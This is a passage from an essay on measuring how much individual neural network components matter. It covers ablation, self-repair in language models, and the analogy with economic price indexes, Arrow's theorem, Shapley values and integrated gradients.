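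The proportions depend heavily on the search method. In circuits of 5,000 connections for the Mary-and-John task, AND, OR and additive connections each make up between 30 and 41 per cent of the total when the search uses ACDC, which tries deleting connections one at a time. With EdgePruning, which adjusts a mask over all the connections together, about 57 per cent are additive. Chen and colleagues also make the noising and denoising circuits roughly equal in size, which by itself keeps the numbers of AND and OR connections close. We therefore can't infer from these figures how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

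The connections into an OR gate nearly always come from attention heads that do the same job, as one would expect of backups. AND gates usually combine input from heads that do different jobs. For example, a head that continues a repeated pattern needs input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that attend to the previous word.

Redundancy can even make the result depend on the order in which a search tests components. Suppose a researcher goes through the running example and permanently deletes any component whose removal has no effect. If she starts with A, she deletes it, which raises B's removal effect to 5, so she keeps B. If she starts with B, she keeps A instead. Chen and colleagues find the same order dependence when they apply ACDC to a small artificial OR gate. Another method, EAP, estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place, so it misses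 both connections to the gate.

Deleting a circuit that misses these connections can leave more of the model's performance intact. When Chen and colleagues used EAP with noising alone to find a 100-connection circuit and then deleted it, GPT-2 small still got 74 per cent of the Mary-and-John prompts right. When they used both directions to choose the same number of connections, accuracy after deletion was 51 per cent.

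### Self-repair

In the running example, B behaves the same whether or not A is active, but components in real networks can change their behaviour when another component is missing. In GPT-2 small, "name mover" heads copy the right name into the answer. Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated these heads and found that backup heads took over much of their work. Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for an ablated one.

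In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues made an early measurement of this compensation, which they called the "Hydra effect". They ablated whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, on a single dataset of factual prompts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% is often enough for an ablation experiment to detect the original component.

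Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct next token (a word or word fragment) with how much that logit changes when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They measured this for every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and ran similar tests on other models up to LLaMA-7B.

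Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better with a head removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70 per cent", fit the data.

Some of the repair came from LayerNorm rather than from another component. Before computing the logits, LayerNorm divides the network's accumulated activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the remaining activations are divided by a smaller number and have a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales up the rest by 2 per cent. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. This explains why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the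 last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no later heads or neurons to compensate for them. They attribute up to about 30 per cent of self-repair to LayerNorm, but warn that this figure is only a rough guide.

Another part comes from "erasure", in which a later component cancels some of what an earlier one wrote. If an earlier component adds 10 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 7, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in LLaMA-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases examined.

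### Backups that were already at work

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair follows a simpler rule than Rushing and Nanda supposed. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' values gradually instead of simply deleting them. On their scale, a dose of +1 is the neuron's actual value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between.

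A backup that switched on only when needed would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contribution of a typical later unit changed along a nearly straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at a dose of zero, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution rose as the core signal weakened. The other 16 had positive slopes and passed the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and then predicted the results at two intermediate ones. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, although another smooth curve might have predicted the results as well.

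A unit with an "own" value of 2 and a γ of −2 contributes nothing in the normal run and 2 at the halfway dose. It follows the same rule in both cases, though it looks like a dormant backup that has switched on. The same rule also helps explain why different ablations produce different amounts of repair. If a core neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes past its value on the false statement instead of just removing the signal.

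Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much higher figure, because setting a neuron's activation to its value on the opposite statement need not shrink the total activation. The study's main limitation is that it covers one task and one position in the text, though a smaller test on GPT-2 small's name task gave similar results. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

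*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports a gradual response. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, other heads suppressed copied words less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. The backup response also grew, but it did not appear when the researchers blocked only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backups, so the direct connection alone can't explain it.

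Researchers can also look for backups deliberately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Ahmad et al., 2026) describes a method that removes the main components first and then measures how much more the remaining ones matter. In the running example, removing A first would expose B as a backup.

### Is self-repair just an artefact?

A defender of a single correct measure could reply that self-repair is an artefact of ablation. Networks never learned to work with parts replaced, so how they respond to ablation may be poor evidence of how they normally operate. On this view, a component's true importance is what it did in the unaltered run.

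The reply is partly right. Rushing and Nanda suspect that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting side effects of putting the network in an unnatural state. The LayerNorm effect is a good example, and a researcher can remove it by holding the scaling factor fixed. They also point out that someone looking for a circuit only needs to know which components belong in it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate may not change the list, although borderline components can be misclassified.

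Ahmad and colleagues' results make the reply harder to apply to the rest. If a later component already counteracts an earlier one in the unaltered run, the ablation has exposed a real feature of that run. In the erasure example, the earlier component wrote 10 and its presence caused the later one to subtract 7, so its direct contribution was 10 and the overall difference it made was 3. Both figures describe the unaltered run, so appealing to that run doesn't settle which one measures the component's importance.

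The reply works best when a backup is idle until the main component fails. The case is then like Suzy and Billy's. If one head copied the name and another would have copied it only in the first one's absence, the unaltered run shows which head copied it. A removal effect near zero would poorly describe the first head's role.

But A and B in the running example are both active from the start. Neither changes when the other is removed, and the example has no rescaling step, so there is no artefact to correct. In the unaltered run, they jointly contribute 5. Since A and B play identical roles, they should presumably get the same score, but giving each a score of 0, 2.5 or 5 would meet that condition.

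## The index-number problem

Economists make a similar choice when they measure inflation. Some prices rise and others fall, and a price index combines all the changes into one number. The result depends on how much weight each price gets, and more than one set of weights is easy to defend. Economists call this the index-number problem.

Suppose a household buys only bread and milk. From one year to the next, the price of bread doubles and the price of milk halves, so the household switches from mostly bread to mostly milk.

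| | Old price | New price | Old quantity | New quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Milk | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The household's old basket cost 14 at the old prices and costs 22 at the new ones. The Laspeyres index, which uses the old quantities, is therefore 22/14, or 1.57. The household's new basket would have cost 22 at the old prices and costs 14 at the new ones, so the Paasche index, which uses the new quantities, is 14/22, or 0.64. Prices have risen by 57 per cent according to the first index and fallen by 36 per cent according to the second. The table contains every price and quantity, so missing data cannot explain the difference.

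Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, call the two formulas "equally plausible" and suggest that anyone who needs a single figure should take an evenly weighted average. The arithmetic mean of the two indexes is 1.10. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which economists call the Fisher index, is 1.00. Diewert and Shimizu prefer the Fisher index because it passes the time reversal test. If an index shows prices doubling from the old year to the new one, it should show them halving when calculated from the new year to the old. The arithmetic mean fails this test because it is 1.10 in both directions, as if prices had risen by 10 per cent whichever year came first. The Fisher index is 1.00 both ways. Among averages that treat the two indexes alike and double when both of them double, only the geometric mean always passes.

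### Choosing by tests

Irving Fisher's 1922 book listed 126 formulas, according to *Reliability of Ideal Indexes* (2022). One way to choose among them is to list the properties a good index should have and discard every formula that lacks any of them. For example, if all the new prices double, the index should double. If the household buys the same basket in both years, the index should equal the change in the cost of that basket. Diewert and Shimizu list twenty-one such tests, and only the Fisher index passes all of them.

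This proves that the Fisher index is the correct one only if the tests are justified. One of them requires the index to be 1 whenever prices are the same in both years, even if the quantities have changed. Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, calls this test somewhat controversial. He also warns that statisticians disagree about which tests matter, so the method can lead to more than one "best" formula.

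Other starting points lead to different formulas. The econometrician Henri Theil imagined picking a unit of spending at random and recording the proportional price change of whatever it bought. With equal weight on the two years' spending patterns, this approach leads to the Törnqvist index, which Diewert and Shimizu treat as the best formula from this statistical point of view. The Törnqvist index is also 1.00 for bread and milk, but only because the example is symmetrical.

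Sometimes no candidate has all the properties people want. de Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, compare three indexes that all split a change in spending exactly into a price part and a quantity part. They look for three further properties:

- The index never falls when a new price rises.
- If all prices change by the same factor, the index equals that factor.
- Combining separate indexes for food, clothing and so on gives the same result as computing the index in one step.

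The Fisher index has the first two properties, the Sato-Vartia index only the second, and the Montgomery-Vartia index only the third. De Boer and Rodrigues therefore offer a decision tree for choosing an index instead of recommending a single one. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes also fail a test called transitivity, which requires, for example, that the change from 2020 to 2021 multiplied by the change from 2021 to 2022 equal the change from 2020 to 2022.

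Tests can show that only one formula, or none, meets a certain set of requirements, but an economist needs some idea of what the index is for to decide which requirements to insist on.

### Choosing by purpose

In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs proposed that a price index should measure how much more a household must spend to keep the same standard of living when prices change. His index is the lowest cost of reaching that standard at the new prices, divided by the lowest cost of reaching it at the old prices. The household can change its basket of goods, for example by replacing bread with milk when bread becomes more expensive.

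Suppose our household likes its two baskets equally well, and each was the cheapest way to live that well at that year's prices. The household spent 14 in both years, so the cost of living has not changed and the Konüs index is exactly 1. The Laspeyres index is too high because it assumes the household would go on buying ten units of bread at double the price. The Paasche index is too low because it assumes the household would have bought mostly milk even when milk was expensive. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) shows that, in general, the Laspeyres index is an upper limit on the change in the cost of the old standard of living, and the Paasche index is a lower limit on the change in the cost of the new one.

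But when the old and new standards of living differ, the measured change in the cost of living still depends on which standard is used. Konüs defined a family of indexes, one for each standard. Oulton (2007), in *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem*, explains that these indexes differ because the share of the budget spent on each product varies with the standard of living. If the price of food rises by 20 per cent, a poor household that spends 60 per cent of its budget on food needs up to 12 per cent more income to live as well as before, while a richer household that spends 15 per cent needs at most 3 per cent more. Oulton estimated such indexes for 70 groups of products in the UK between 1974 and 2004, and found that the results depended significantly on which year's standard of living was used as the reference.

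The economic approach also assumes that households have consistent preferences and satisfy them as cheaply as possible, which Diewert acknowledges as a major objection. Even so, it improves on asking for *the* price level, because the remaining choice, which standard of living to use as the reference, now has a meaning. A government that wants to protect poor pensioners, for example, has a reason to use theirs.

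### Why the path matters

The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes compare two dates and ignore whatever happened in between. In the 1920s François Divisia proposed to follow prices continuously, weighting each tiny proportional change by the product's share of spending at that moment:

d ln P = s₁ d ln p₁ + s₂ d ln p₂ + …

Here P is the index, p₁ is the price of the first product and s₁ is its current share of spending. Adding up the tiny changes gives the index for the whole period. The weights are always up to date, so this method may seem to avoid the choice between the old basket and the new one.

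The choice remains because the Divisia index depends on the order in which prices and quantities change, even when the starting and end points are the same. Suppose the prices of bread and milk change first, while the household still buys its old basket, and the household switches baskets afterwards. All the price movement happens with the old quantities, so the Divisia index equals the Laspeyres index, 1.57. The switch adds nothing because no price moves during it. If the household switches first and the prices change afterwards, the Divisia index equals the Paasche index, 0.64.

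The two histories can also form a loop. Prices change while the household buys the old basket, and then the household switches to the new one. Prices return to their old levels while it buys the new basket, and then it switches back. Each of the two price changes multiplies the index by 1.57, so the index finishes at 2.47 even though every price and quantity is back where it began. Oulton notes that a Divisia index is free of this problem only if all income elasticities equal one, meaning that households divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. But richer households spend a smaller share on food.

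Balk (2005) reports in *Divisia price and quantity indices* that every index comparing two periods is equivalent to following a particular path between them. So an economist who picks a formula has in effect picked a path, even if the formula uses only the two end points.

Suppose the price of a single product rises from 2 to 3 and the quantity sold rises from 10 to 14, so spending rises from 20 to 42. Of the extra 22, 10 comes from the higher price on the original quantity and 8 from the extra quantity at the original price. The other 4 exists only because both changed, and the path determines how it is divided. If the price changes first, the 4 counts toward the quantity's share, and if the quantity changes first, it counts toward the price's share. If they change together in a straight line, 2 counts toward each.

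In *Using Additional Information in Structural Decomposition Analysis*, Fernández Vázquez, Los and Ramos Carvajal describe a family of curved paths that can give either factor any share of this interaction. In an economy, the path is partly a question of fact, and they use data from the intervening years to estimate which path the factors probably took. When they applied the method to labour costs in Spanish industries from 1980 to 1994, the estimated division often differed substantially from the usual average.

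### Components in place of prices

The leftover 4 corresponds to r in the formula for two causes, which is the extra effect when both are on. With more than two factors, there are more such terms to divide and more ways to divide them. To measure one factor's effect, an analyst has to hold the others at some values. De Boer and Rodrigues say holding them at their starting values is known as the Laspeyres perspective, and holding them at their final values as the Paasche perspective.

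Instead of choosing one perspective, analysts often average over all the orders in which the factors can change. Five factors can change one at a time in 120 orders. The factor of interest changes first in 24 of these, while the other four still have their starting values, so the Laspeyres perspective gets a weight of 1/5. The Paasche perspective, in which the other four have already changed, also gets 1/5. The settings in between share the rest, with 1/20 for each setting in which one or three of the other factors have changed and 1/30 for each in which two have changed.

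This average is both the Shapley value and an index-number formula. De Boer and Rodrigues report that, for changes measured as differences, it is identical to an extension of a formula T. L. Bennet published in 1920. With two factors, Bennet's formula is the mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche versions. For changes measured as ratios, the geometric version of the average is a generalised Fisher index. Siegel worked out this index in 1945, eight years before Shapley published his value. Researchers who study energy use and emissions later reinvented both formulas under several other names.

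These identities are established results about formulas. Extending them from price indexes to neural networks is an analogy, which de Boer and Rodrigues do not draw because their subject is carbon dioxide emissions. The analogy treats the state in which every component has its replacement value as the old year, and the actual run as the new year. A component's restoration effect is then its Laspeyres version, because the other components stay at their starting values, and its removal effect is its Paasche version, because the others have their final values. The analogy holds algebraically, because in both cases several variables move from one set of values to another and the goal is to divide the resulting change among them.

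*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case closer to that of networks, in which an analyst sets the inputs of an economic model to zero one after another. It points out that the order matters unless the effects simply add. In its example, one input adds a fixed amount to the outcome and two others interact. The first input gets the same credit in every order, as C does in the running example. The credit for the other two depends on the order, as it does for A and B, and the Shapley value gives each half of the interaction.

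### Weighing restoration against removal

The mean of the removal and restoration effects is only one compromise. More generally, one could put a weight p on restoration and 1 − p on removal, with p anywhere between 0 and 1. In the running example the scores are

A: 5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p

C: 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2.

A and B have the same score. A and C tie when 5p = 2, or p = 0.4. C is more important than A when p is below 0.4 and less important when p is above it. Someone who reports only the mean has chosen p = 0.5, which is close to the point where the ranking flips.

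The three scores sum to 10p + 2, which equals the output of 7 only when p is 0.5. This is an argument for choosing exactly 0.5, but only for someone who wants the scores to add up to the output. A researcher looking for components to delete may not care whether they do.

With three or more components, some averages do not have this form because they also use settings where some, but not all, of the other components are active. Suppose a network's output is 6 when at least two of its three components are active and 0 otherwise. Restoring one component alone doesn't change the output, and neither does removing one from the full set, so the score is 0 for every p. But when exactly one of the other two is active, adding the component raises the output by 6. This happens in a third of the orders in which the components can be added, so its Shapley value is 2.

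Some rankings are the same under every choice of weights. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers in it, so if component X's smallest marginal effect, over all settings of the other components, is greater than component Y's largest, X outranks Y under every weighting. A's marginal effect ranges from 0 to 5 and C's is always 2, which lies inside A's range, so this test does not rank them. If C's were always 6, C would outrank A however removal and restoration were weighted.

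The range test is strict because it allows different weights for X and Y. If both must have the same weight p, X only has to score higher than Y on both removal and restoration. For example, if X scores 3 on removal and 6 on restoration, and Y scores 1 and 5, then X scores higher at every p, even though the two ranges overlap. A and C fail this easier test too, because one scores higher on removal and the other on restoration.

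### Arrow's theorem and degrees of causation

Baron and colleagues go further than saying that the choice of weights is open. They argue that no acceptable way of combining the different measures exists. Their Argument from Aggregation has three premises:

1. Overall degrees of causation must provide a single ranking of an effect's causes, in which any two causes can be compared and the comparisons never go round in a circle.
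2. Being "overall no less a cause" depends on several underlying dimensions, such as necessity and sufficiency.
3. No method of combining the dimensions into an overall ranking meets all the reasonable constraints on such a method.

Therefore, "overall no less a cause" does not express a single ranking, so nothing can serve the purpose that degrees of causation are meant to serve.

They defend the first premise by pointing to responsibility. If degrees of causation are to decide who deserves the greater punishment, they have to say who was more of a cause overall. For the second they compare causation with health, since a person can have good blood pressure and bad cholesterol. The third premise rests on a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking can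 satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. Baron and colleagues put dimensions of causation in place of voters and causes in place of candidates. The conditions then become:

- The method works for every possible pattern of underlying rankings.
- If one cause is ahead of another on every dimension, it is ahead overall.
- The overall ranking of two causes doesn't depend on how they compare with some third cause.
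- No single dimension always decides the result.

Baron and colleagues think an overall measure of causation could hardly do without any of these conditions. Without the second, the overall ranking would not summarize the dimensions. Without the fourth, one dimension alone would be the degree of causation. They admit that voting theorists sometimes give up the third, but they find it implausible that the ranking of two people responsible for a bankruptcy should change because of facts about somebody else. They also say that versions of the theorem hold even if the first condition is relaxed to exclude some patterns.

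An example with three components, D, E and F, and invented numbers is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a researcher measures each component's removal effect, its restoration effect, and its removal effect with a different replacement value.

| Component | Removal | Restoration | Removal, other replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 4 | 5 |

D beats E on two of the three measures, E beats F on two, and F beats D on two, so a majority vote among the measures produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Awarding two points for first place and one for second avoids cycles, but here all three components tie with three points each. This method also violates the third condition, because the points for D and E depend on where F ranks.

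All nine numbers are changes in the same output metric, so they share a unit and can be added. The totals are 11 for D, 12 for E and 10 for F, which puts E first. Arrow's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it concerns methods that use only the order of the components on each measure. Such a method would treat D's lead of 7 to 5 on removal the same as a lead of 5.1 to 5.

Adding even satisfies the conditions as Baron and colleagues word them. They require the overall ranking of two causes to depend only on those causes' values on each dimension, and the totals for D and E don't involve F. A sum also works for any set of numbers, ranks one cause above another when it scores higher on every measure, and doesn't let any single measure always determine the ranking. The third premise is therefore false for measures that share a unit. It is more convincing for some of the dimensions that philosophers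 have proposed, because nobody knows how to weigh seconds of closeness in time against joules of transferred energy. But necessity and sufficiency can both be expressed as probabilities, so the theorem has less force than it seems to even for the philosophers' dimensions.

A shared unit doesn't determine how much weight each measure should get. If removal with the first replacement value counts double, the totals become 18 for D, 17 for E and 11 for F, and D comes first. If the last column counts double instead, they become 14, 14 and 15, and F comes first. The measures can therefore be combined into one ranking, which Arrow's theorem seemed to rule out, but the ranking depends on the weights chosen. Baron and colleagues could fairly say that no set of weights is right in general. They make that point with their story about the co-authors, which doesn't need the theorem.

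A particular purpose can still fix the weights. If the purpose is to delete one component, only the effect of removal counts, measured with the replacement value that matches the deletion. A single measure then always determines the result, which is objectionable in an overall measure of causation but not in a score used only for deletion.

The other option is to give up a complete ranking. Baron and colleagues accept that one could combine the dimensions acceptably by leaving some pairs of causes uncompared, but they think such a ranking would be useless for assigning responsibility. It may be good enough for a researcher deciding which components to study first. The range test produces this kind of ranking. It places some components above others under every weighting and leaves pairs such as A and C unranked.

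### Where the analogy fails

An economist can observe what the household bought at the old prices and at the new ones, but not what it would have bought at the new prices to live exactly as well as before. Diewert therefore describes the true cost-of-living index as unobservable, and the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes are useful partly because they bound it. By contrast, a researcher studying a neural network can compute any counterfactual.

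Better data on households could show where the true cost of living lies between two indexes. In the running example, the table already contains all eight outputs, so no further run could narrow the gap between A's scores of 0 and 5. Those scores are not limits on an unknown true importance. In a large network, the researcher can run any given setting, but there are too many to run them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so each head has a marginal effect for each of about 10⁴³ settings of the others. Sampling can estimate the average of these effects, but only after someone has chosen how to weight the settings.

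Economists also have an advantage over network researchers, because prices and quantities actually follow some path from one year to the next. Fernández Vázquez and colleagues could therefore look for evidence about that path. In the running example, the network never passes through a state in which A has its actual value and B has its replacement value during the actual run, so the researcher has to construct any path between the actual and replacement values.

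Economists can often leave the choice of formula unsettled, too, because the changes they study are small. De Boer and Rodrigues split the change in Dutch carbon dioxide emissions between 2004 and 2005 into five factors. For electricity and gas supply, the largest emitter, their three additive formulas gave −5,314, −5,253 and −5,304 million kilograms for the effect of lower emissions per unit of output, a difference of little more than 1 per cent. Ablation is a much larger change, so the choice of formula can matter far more.

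## Whether axioms single out one measure

Lloyd Shapley's theorem of 1953 is the best argument for a single correct measure. Shapley asked how a group should divide what its members earn together, and proved that only one formula meets four modest conditions. For a network, the thing to divide is the total change in output between the run with every component replaced and the actual run, which is 7 in the running example. The conditions are then:

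1. The scores add up to the total.
2. A component that makes no difference in any setting of the others (a null component) scores zero.
3. Two components that make the same difference in every setting get the same score (symmetry).
4. If the output metric is the sum of two other metrics, a component's score is the sum of its scores on those two (additivity).

Let n be the number of components and v(S) the output when only the components in the set S are active. The Shapley value of component i is the sum, over every set S of other components, of

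[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is i's marginal effect. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. With three components that share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member and 1/3 when S has two. A's marginal effect is 5 when B is inactive and 0 otherwise, so A scores 5/3 + 5/6 = 2.5. B also scores 2.5 and C scores 2, which makes 7.

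The conditions determine every score in the running example. Its output multiplies out to 5a + 5b − 5ab + 2c, and each term can be treated as a separate metric. Only A matters to the first term, so A gets all 5. In the third term, A and B are interchangeable and C has no effect, so A and B get −2.5 each. Additivity then gives A a score of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Every table of outputs has such an expansion, so the same steps always lead to exactly one set of scores.

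This procedure splits the interaction between two causes equally, even when their roles are very unequal. If the output were 10a + 4ab, B would have no effect without A, but each would still get half of the 4, so A would score 12 and B would score 2.

The result depends on symmetry. Switching the components on in one fixed order, with A first, gives scores of 5, 0 and 2, which satisfy the other three conditions. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose SHAP method made Shapley values popular in machine learning, claimed that a related set of axioms did not need symmetry. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) refutes that claim, also by using a fixed order.

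### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the theorem to components. They scored the 17,216 filters (units that look for one pattern across an image) of Inception-v3, an image classifier, using accuracy as the output metric and each filter's average output as its replacement value. Testing every set of filters was impossible, so they sampled random orders for restoring them and concentrated on filters whose place in the top 100 was still in doubt. They also skipped the early part of each order, because a network with only a few active filters classifies nothing correctly. For the same reason, restoring one filter by itself would barely change accuracy.

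Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8 per cent. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The highest-scoring filters clearly matter together, but the test can't show that Shapley's formula is correct, because any other score with the same top ten and top twenty filters would give the same results.

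### Whether the scores must add up

Removal and restoration effects also meet the null, symmetry and additivity conditions. Only the requirement that components' scores add up to the total excludes them, so the argument for a single measure depends mostly on that requirement.

The requirement that scores add up to the total is hard to dispute in Shapley's original problem, because a group that has earned 7 dollars can't pay its members 12. Causal contributions don't have to divide a fixed total, which is why the figures for smoking and asbestos could correctly sum to 164 per cent. Scores need to add up only for particular uses, such as reporting what fraction of an output a list of components accounts for.

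Without the total condition, there are many other candidates. One is the Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power and which gives equal weight to every setting of the other components. It also has a causal reading based on the NESS test, which legal theorists use for overdetermined outcomes. Under this test, a cause is a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The causal reading counts how many such sets each cause is necessary to.

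Suppose the metric for the running example is 1 if the output is at least 6 and 0 otherwise. The network then needs C and at least one of A and B to score 1. The sets that meet this condition are {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. C is necessary in all three, A only in the first and B only in the second, so the counts are 3 for C and 1 each for A and B. Dividing by their total gives 3/5 for C and 1/5 each for A and B. These shares are the Banzhaf index scaled to sum to 1. The Shapley values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B.

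Here the two indexes agree on the order, but they don't always. Suppose three components together add 24 to the output only when all three are active, and a fourth adds 7 whenever it is active, so it scores 7 on both indexes. Each of the three has a Shapley value of 8, which ranks it above the fourth. But each has a Banzhaf score of only 6, which ranks it below the fourth, because the other two are both active in just a quarter of the settings.

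All the scores so far measure a component's effect under random ablation. In the running example with the original metric, if each other component is independently active with probability t, A's expected marginal effect is 5(1 − t).

| Chance that each other component is active | A's expected effect | Name of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Restoration effect |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | Banzhaf index |
| 1 | 0 | Removal effect |
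| Averaged over all chances from 0 to 1 | 2.5 | Shapley value |

Each row gives the exact result of a possible experiment. The Shapley row has the advantage that its scores always sum to the total, but that makes it more convenient for accounting, not more causal. (Scaling the Banzhaf scores to sum to the total repairs the first condition and breaks the fourth, because the scaling factor changes with the metric.)

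Averaging can also give a score of 0 to a component that affects performance. To illustrate how their method handles interactions, Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that help when both are present or both absent and do harm when only one is present. Suppose performance is 6 in the first two cases and 0 otherwise. Whichever neuron is added first lowers performance by 6, and the second raises it by 6. Averaged over both orders, each neuron's Shapley value is 0, although adding or removing either one always changes performance by 6. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) similarly proves that, for some functions, an input feature that is relevant to the prediction gets a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value.

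### Additivity

Ghorbani and Zou give a practical reason for additivity. Several hospitals may test the same model on private patient data. If scores add across tests, each hospital can report its own scores and somebody else can combine them. Additivity is sensible to want when the metrics being added are real.

But the uniqueness proof also adds metrics that nobody would measure. The term −5ab in the running example comes from the algebra, and no part of the network inhibits the output when A and B are both active. There is no obvious causal reason why A's role in an "or" should equal its role as an independent cause plus its role in an imaginary inhibitor. More generally, joining two causal systems makes a third with its own structure, and a component's contribution to the third need not be a function of its contributions to the first two.

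The Shapley value can be defended without additivity, the weakest premise in the argument for it. In 1985 H. Peyton Young derived the same formula from symmetry, the total condition and a condition that replaces additivity. Young's condition requires that if a component's marginal effects in one system are at least as large as in another, in every setting, its score is at least as large too. This is much closer to what people mean by a causal contribution. But removal effects, restoration effects and the Banzhaf index also satisfy Young's condition, so the argument for the Shapley value depends even more on the total condition.

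### What fixes the game

Even a researcher who accepts every condition has to choose the function v to apply them to, which game theorists call the game. In Shapley's problem, v is a matter of fact, because each possible group of members would earn a certain amount. For a network, the researcher constructs v by choosing inputs, replacement values and an output metric.

The ranking from Shapley's formula can reverse when only the metric changes. With the raw output as the metric, A and B each have a Shapley value of 2.5 and C has 2. With the pass mark at 6, C has 2/3 and A and B have 1/6 each. With the pass mark at 4, A and B have 1/2 each and C has 0. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this issue for a standard statistical model whose result can be read as log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision.

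Sundararajan and Najmi document the many different games people had already used to explain predictions. Some researchers retrained the model without the missing features, some averaged over the features' possible values, and some substituted values from a fixed baseline input. The results differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" for this purpose.

One of their examples is a model that computes y² and ignores x. It outputs 25 for the input x = 5, y = 5. Almost all the training examples have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. One version of the method represents known features by averaging the model's output over the training examples that share their values. Only one kind of example has x = 5, so x alone identifies it and gets half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. The version with a fixed baseline gives x no credit. The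 null condition holds in both versions, but it guarantees a zero score for features the model ignores only when the baseline is fixed.

Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), arguing that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve doesn't match what people use them for. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the trouble to which sets of features are counted. In game theory any group of players could form, but some sets of features arguably should not count towards an explanation. The objection seems stronger for components, since most possible settings replace about half the network at once, and nothing like that happens when the network runs normally.

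### Integrated gradients and its uniqueness claims

Integrated gradients is a path attribution that moves all the components together in a straight line from their replacement values to their actual values. Each component's share is the sum of its small effects along the way. In the running example, let a, b and c take values between 0 and 1. The output's slope with respect to a is 5(1 − b). On the straight line, b equals t, the fraction of the distance covered, so A's share is the integral of 5(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 2.5. B gets 2.5 and C gets 2.

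This matches the Shapley values because the formula never multiplies a component by itself. Another network could have the output 5(a + b − a²b) + 2c, which matches all eight rows of the running example's table. The Shapley values are unchanged, but the straight path now assigns 5/3 to A and 10/3 to B. The difference comes entirely from how the network behaves when A is partly active.

Other paths give different shares, much as they did for the price index. If A moves first, B stays at 0 while A moves, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. If A moves last, the shares are reversed.

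Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. They claimed that only path methods satisfy a set of axioms that includes the total condition (which they call completeness), and they argued for the straight path, citing symmetry and simplicity. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed that the claim about path methods was false as stated. The claim relied on Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing costs, in a setting where serving more demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks.

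The gap matters because it allows paths that deactivate components after activating them. In the running example, one such path activates A and then B, deactivates A and then B, and finally activates A, B and C in that order. A gains 5 twice and B loses 5 once, so the shares are A 10, B −5 and C 2. They still add up to 7, and a null component would still get zero, but B's share is negative even though activating B never lowers the output.

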